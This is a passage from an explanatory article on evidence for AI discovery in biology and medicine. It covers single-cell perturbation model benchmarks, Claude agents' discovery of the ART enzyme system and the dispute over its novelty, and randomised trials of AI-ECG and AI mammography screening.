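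A second task asked for the effect of changing a gene that the model had never seen changed. None of the deep models consistently beat the average effect of all the other changes, or this linear formula:

Y ≈ G · W · Pᵀ + b

The formula predicts gene activity (Y) from short lists of numbers describing the measured genes (G) and the changed genes (P), weights that link them (W), and each gene's average activity (b). It gave the best predictions when P came from perturbation experiments on another type of cell. Pre-training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This fits what happened in Go, where self-play recorded the results of moves people would not try, while human games mainly showed what people already did.

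Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. They acknowledge using only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other groups reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method beat the leading deep models. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets.

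Predicting the average effect can work well because many perturbations affect cells in the same way, for example by slowing their growth. A model can then score well by predicting slow growth every time, without learning what any particular gene does. Similarly, a model can appear to detect pneumonia when it is only recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, describes the dispute as unsettled and notes that several newer benchmarks use measures on which the large models do better. The choice of measure matters to a drug company looking for a few promising candidates, which needs a model that ranks good ones at the top of its list even if the model's average error is large.

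The choice of baseline matters too. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that the linear model in one earlier comparison seems to have predicted no change for every unseen perturbation, which made it easy to beat. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* later used their stronger linear formula for some of its comparisons. Simple methods remain competitive, however. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (July 2026) reports this result on four datasets, though for a different task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a treatment.

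Some newer models are tested in the laboratory as well as on benchmarks. *SCALE* (2026) predicted how blood cells would respond to cytokines, signalling proteins such as interferon, and used the predictions to choose cytokines for a new experiment. It scored each one partly on whether it was predicted to activate cells that attack tumours, and subtracted points for predicted responses that suppress immunity. The experiment measured only the activation of two types of attacking cell, so it could not confirm the whole score.

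The silmitasertib experiment is compatible with these benchmarks, because a model with mediocre average accuracy can still make a valuable prediction. But the benchmarks make it unsafe to treat that experiment as evidence that cell models can generally predict how cells respond. In a fairer test, researchers would use a model and a simple formula to pick 50 drugs each, mix the two lists, and have a laboratory test all the drugs without knowing which method picked each one.

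### An enzyme system without a known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input. They searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They then scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

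One report described an enzyme next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The row resembles a CRISPR array, part of a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. CRISPR arrays store pieces of genetic code that guide an enzyme to its target, so a similar row beside another enzyme is worth investigating.

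The agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that this is an advantage over conventional searches, which sort sequences by features chosen in advance and miss any others. A human expert can spot an oddity without looking for it, but cannot read billions of sequences. The researchers also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA and linked them to the agent's noticing the repeats.

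Repeated DNA is a familiar idea, though, so biologists could understand the agent's report as soon as they read it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat. The agent searched a very large amount of data, but it used concepts that people already had.

Laboratory evidence so far supports the predictions only in part. Cells transcribe the row of repeats into separate short RNAs. In data from one infected bacterium, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA after 15 minutes. This suggests the repeats have a function, but the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Nobody knows what the system is for, and there is no evidence that it edits genes.

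People also dispute who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who studied such systems at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished doctoral work describes "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The company denies that it did.

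Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it is more plausible that the search relied on more human knowledge and direction than the company's description implies. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a related point in Recul's report. Four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and he thinks such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

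Outsiders cannot yet compare Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's results. If the two match, at least one person had already noticed the pattern, so the finding would not be new to people. If they don't match, the agents may have been first, but any specialist reading the same stretch of DNA could have made the same observation.

The larger scientific question is what ART does. Researchers could disable the enzyme in one group of viruses and remove the repeats from another, then compare how well each group infects bacteria. They could also mix the purified enzyme with the short RNAs and see whether it makes DNA from them.

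## Clinical trials of signals doctors cannot read

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which doctors or patients get a model's predictions. The two groups should then be alike in everything else, including anything missing from the records. The sepsis programs seem never to have been tested this way, but researchers have run such trials of several models that analyse electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

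Trials can show whether a signal is real in new patients and whether patients do better when doctors act on it. A model can detect a real signal without helping patients, since finding a disease earlier is useful only if earlier treatment helps. People disagree about whether anyone needs to understand a signal before doctors use it.

### Signs of atrial fibrillation in a normal tracing

In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating. Blood can clot inside them, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Drugs that prevent clots lower this risk but can cause bleeding, so doctors want to confirm the condition before prescribing them. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (2025) explains that a diagnosis requires an ECG showing the abnormal rhythm for at least 30 seconds. The rhythm is irregular and lacks distinct P waves, the small bumps that electricity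 makes as it crosses the upper chambers. It often comes and goes without symptoms, so a routine ten-second ECG can easily miss it.

Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, tried to detect atrial fibrillation from ECGs recorded while the heart was beating normally. They used 649,931 such tracings from 180,922 adults at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. They labelled a patient positive if any of the patient's ECGs at the clinic had shown atrial fibrillation or the related rhythm atrial flutter. Negative patients had no such ECG and no diagnosis in their records. For positive patients, the team used normal tracings starting 31 days before the first recorded episode, because they assumed the atria had already changed by then.

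The network received 40,000 voltages from each tracing, 5,000 from each of eight electrical views of the heart. The team trained it on 70% of the patients, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the other 20%. Its AUROC was 0.87 using a single normal tracing per patient. Paul Friedman, the cardiologist who led the work, compares this to looking at the ocean today and knowing that it had big waves yesterday, in Healio's *AI may identify AF in patients during normal sinus rhythm* (2019).

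The team's explanation is that atria prone to fibrillation often have enlarged muscle cells, scar tissue or stretched walls, all of which could slightly alter the electrical signal. Part of the atria may even be fibrillating while the ECG looks normal. Attia and colleagues cite a study that found this in nearly a quarter of patients who had an ultrasound scan of the heart from inside the gullet. Cardiologists had already measured features of the P wave linked to the condition, but none predicted it well enough on its own. The explanation is plausible, but the team could not identify what the network was using.

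The network may also have detected the effects of treatment. At least half of the positive patients' test tracings were taken on or after the day of their first recorded episode, when some would have been taking drugs to control their heart rhythm. The same group had previously shown that a network can estimate levels of such drugs from an ECG. Attia and colleagues found that the AUROC rose to 0.90 when they used only tracings from after the episode. In *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022) also got their best results when they included later tracings. Fibrillation itself changes the atria, which could explain the same pattern, so these results don't show that the network relied on the drugs' effects.

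Age may also contribute, because atrial fibrillation is much more common in older people, and the paper doesn't say how well age alone would have done. Predicting future cases is a harder test. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*, a 2026 review, the Mayo model scored only about 0.69 on a measure similar to AUROC at predicting new cases in a general population.

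### How many flagged patients have the condition

The network's sensitivity, the share of people with atrial fibrillation that it flagged, was 79.0%. Its specificity, the share of people without it that it cleared, was 79.5%. In the test group, 8.4% of patients had the condition. The share of flagged patients who have it is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

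Out of 1,000 such patients, 84 have atrial fibrillation, and the network flags 66 of them. It also flags 188 of the 916 who don't have it. So only 66 of the 254 flagged patients, or 26%, have the condition. If 2% of people had it, as might be true of a younger and healthier group, the share would fall to about 7%.

Attia and colleagues point out that some apparent false alarms may have been patients with unrecorded atrial fibrillation. But most flagged patients probably don't have the condition, so a flag should lead to further testing before any treatment starts.

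### Looking for the condition in new patients

The Mayo team then tested whether the network could find cases that doctors had missed. *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (Noseworthy et al., 2022) reports a trial of 1,003 people from 40 American states. Their average age was 74, and all had risk factors for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation. The network used their existing ECGs to sort them into high-risk and low-risk groups, and the participants wore a heart monitor for an average of 22 days.

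The monitors detected atrial fibrillation in 48 of 633 high-risk people (7.6%) and six of 370 low-risk people (1.6%). Finding one case meant monitoring about 13 people in the high-risk group and 62 in the low-risk group. None of these people had previously been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, so drugs for it cannot explain the difference. Age might explain part of it, because the trial's main comparison doesn't adjust for any age difference between the groups.

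The trial was not randomised, so the researchers compared participants with similar people who had not enrolled. Over about ten months, doctors found atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of high-risk participants and 3.6% of their matches. In the low-risk group, the figures were 2.4% and 0.9%. Doctors therefore found the condition nearly three times as often in participants in both groups, although the low-risk difference could be due to chance. Most of the increase probably came from wearing a monitor, while the network identified the people most worth monitoring.

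This trial did not establish whether the screening prevented strokes. Noseworthy acknowledged in Medical Xpress' *AI-guided screening uses electrocardiogram data* (2022) that researchers still had to show that treatment benefits people whose atrial fibrillation is found through screening. People with short, rare episodes may have less to gain from drugs that can cause bleeding.

### Finding weak hearts

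The evidence is stronger for detecting a weak heart. Doctors measure the heart's pumping strength by its ejection fraction, the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. This requires an ultrasound scan, which costs too much to give everyone. Attia and colleagues report that an earlier network of theirs detected weak hearts from ECGs with an AUROC of 0.93.

Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, tested this kind of model in a trial called EAGLE. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to two groups, only one of which received the model's results. The trial included 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG as part of their routine care. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in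 the group with the model and 1.6% in the other, a difference of about one diagnosis for every 200 patients.

The most informative results are for the 6% of patients the model flagged in each group. Doctors did not see the flags in the comparison group. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a later analysis of the trial, gives the number of flagged patients. The last row below is calculated from the two rows above it.

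| Flagged patients | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 664 | 692 |
| Had a heart scan | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Diagnoses as a share of scans | 38% | 39% |

The comparison group shows that the signal is real. Doctors in this group could not see the model's flags and ordered scans for their own reasons. About 38% of the scans of flagged patients led to a diagnosis. The trial's totals imply a figure of about 5% for patients the model had not flagged.

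The trial also suggests that doctors learned something new from the model's alerts. For every 100 flagged patients, the alerts led to about 12 more scans and five more diagnoses. Doctors would not otherwise have ordered these extra scans within 90 days, yet the scans revealed a weak heart about as often as those doctors ordered without alerts. If doctors had only been reminded to scan more people, they would probably have found fewer cases.

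The alerts put some pressure on doctors. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes emails that suggested a scan, with further emails if the doctor neither ordered one nor gave a reason. Even so, half of the flagged patients did not have a scan.

### Later trials of the same idea

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. Alerts to doctors outside the cardiology department again led to more diagnoses of a weak heart, mainly by prompting more referrals to cardiologists (29.3% of high-risk patients, against 23.5%). The two groups did not differ in deaths within 30 days.

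A third trial, by Adedinsewo and colleagues, enrolled 1,232 women in Nigeria during or after pregnancy. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that doctors found a weak heart in 4.1% of the women who had AI screening and 2.0% of the others. However, the trial's rules required a heart scan for every woman in the screening group. That alone could have raised the number of diagnoses, so the result is weak evidence that the model helped.

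*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled the three trials and estimated that screening increased new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). The paper describes the evidence as highly certain in the text but rates its certainty as low in a table. The low rating is easier to defend, partly because the trials differed so much and one of them scanned everyone in the screening group. A search in September 2026 found no other completed trials, but two were under way.

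*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, notes that neither the American nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show that patients benefit. Other trials provide indirect evidence that they might, because treating a weak heart slowed its progression to heart failure. But people diagnosed through screening may be less ill than the patients in those trials.

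Such models are already in commercial use. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) relays a company's announcement that it is selling a model the US regulator has cleared for detecting a low ejection fraction. Medicare, the American public insurer, pays about $136 for each assessment.

### An alert that reduced deaths

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, measured deaths directly. Their model used an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying. They studied 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan and randomly chose, for each patient, whether the doctor would receive the model's report and any warning. The model sent a warning if the patient's score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population, as it was for about 10% of patients in the trial.

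Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference of roughly 55 deaths. The hazard ratio, which compares the groups' death rates, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. Because the upper end of the interval is so close to 1, the true benefit could be very small. The reduction was concentrated among high-risk patients, as expected if the warnings caused it. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* reports seven fewer deaths per 100 patients in that group and calls the trial a major milestone.

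Nobody knows exactly how the alerts saved lives, but a likely reason is that high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Deaths from heart disease among them fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about two of the seven deaths prevented per 100 patients, so most of the prevented deaths must have had other causes. In the comparison group, patients with high scores also died more often of cancer and sepsis, so the model seems to detect severe illness in general.

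Some of what the model detects is already familiar to doctors, since its scores rose with age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs. A simpler alert based on those measurements might have saved as many lives. The trial could have tested this by adding a third group of patients whose doctors received that alert. The same doctors also treated patients in both the alert group and the comparison group. If intensive-care beds were scarce, flagged patients could have received some beds that would otherwise have gone to the comparison group, which would make the alerts look more effective than they were.

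Several of the researchers could profit from sales of the model outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Independent teams need to repeat the trial, especially since the August 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other randomised trial whose main result was a reduction in deaths. For now, this trial is the best evidence that acting on a signal nobody can fully explain helps patients.

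### Breast screening and cancers that radiologists recognise

Medical AI can also help patients without finding anything new to doctors. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious places on the images, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

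*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is about 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily arise by chance, though AusDoc's headline presents it as a 12% cut. The result met the trial's aim, which was to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than double reading.

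Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women both with and without AI, according to epocrates. Some of the additional cancers may have been too slow-growing to ever cause harm.

None of these benefits requires a signal that humans could not conceive of. Most of the improvement can come from directing radiologists' attention to the right places. If the AI marks a small shadow that a tired radiologist has missed, the radiologist can look again and recognise it as a possible tumour. The risk score might draw on patterns that radiologists cannot see, but it was used to decide how many of them would read the image. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

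*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients in which AI sped up treatment by checking ECGs for a type of heart attack that cardiologists can already diagnose from them. In the emergency department, the median time from a patient's arrival to the procedure that reopens the blocked artery fell from 96 minutes to 82.

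### Whether anyone needs to understand the signal

One argument for using unexplained predictions is that patients care about the result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If a randomised trial shows that fewer patients die when doctors receive an alert, the finding holds for the hospitals in the trial even if the model relies on a confounder. Explanations such as saliency maps can also give false confidence.

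A second test strengthens this argument. In EAGLE, doctors did not have to trust the model's reasoning, because a flag led to a heart scan that showed whether the model was right. A false alarm led to an unnecessary scan but did not by itself put anyone on heart drugs.

The main argument for understanding a signal first is that a trial covers only certain hospitals, machines and patients. All the tracings in Attia and colleagues' study came from one manufacturer's ECG machines. Without knowing what the ECG network uses, nobody can yet predict whether a new machine, a newly popular drug or a patient's other conditions will make its score misleading. Attia and colleagues compare the score to glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over a period of time. But doctors know why that test works. Sugar gradually attaches to haemoglobin in red blood cells, so doctors can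 predict that the result can be misleadingly low in people whose red cells die early.

Hospitals can reduce this danger, even when nobody can explain the signal, by repeating the checks for artefacts on their own patients and continuing to compare the model's flags with scans. This is harder for a model that predicts death, because no scan can confirm its warning and successful treatment prevents the death it predicted. The doctor also has to work out what is wrong with the patient before choosing a treatment.

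Understanding a prediction matters most when doctors would treat a patient on that prediction alone. Up to a third of strokes have no known cause, and undetected atrial fibrillation is responsible for many of them. Attia and colleagues suggest that their network might identify patients who would benefit from anti-clotting drugs without a confirmed diagnosis. Trials that gave these drugs to a broad range of patients with unexplained strokes found no benefit and more bleeding. An explanation of the network's predictions could help doctors judge which ones to believe, but only a trial in patients the network flags could show that treating them does more good than harm.

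Attia and colleagues suggest looking inside the network partly because understanding it could also lead to new treatments. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood*, a 2026 study, has begun to examine which features of the heart go with a high or low score in people known to have atrial fibrillation. None of the ECG trials tried to teach cardiologists what the networks detect, as researchers did with photographs of the retina, so we still don't know whether doctors could learn to read the signal.
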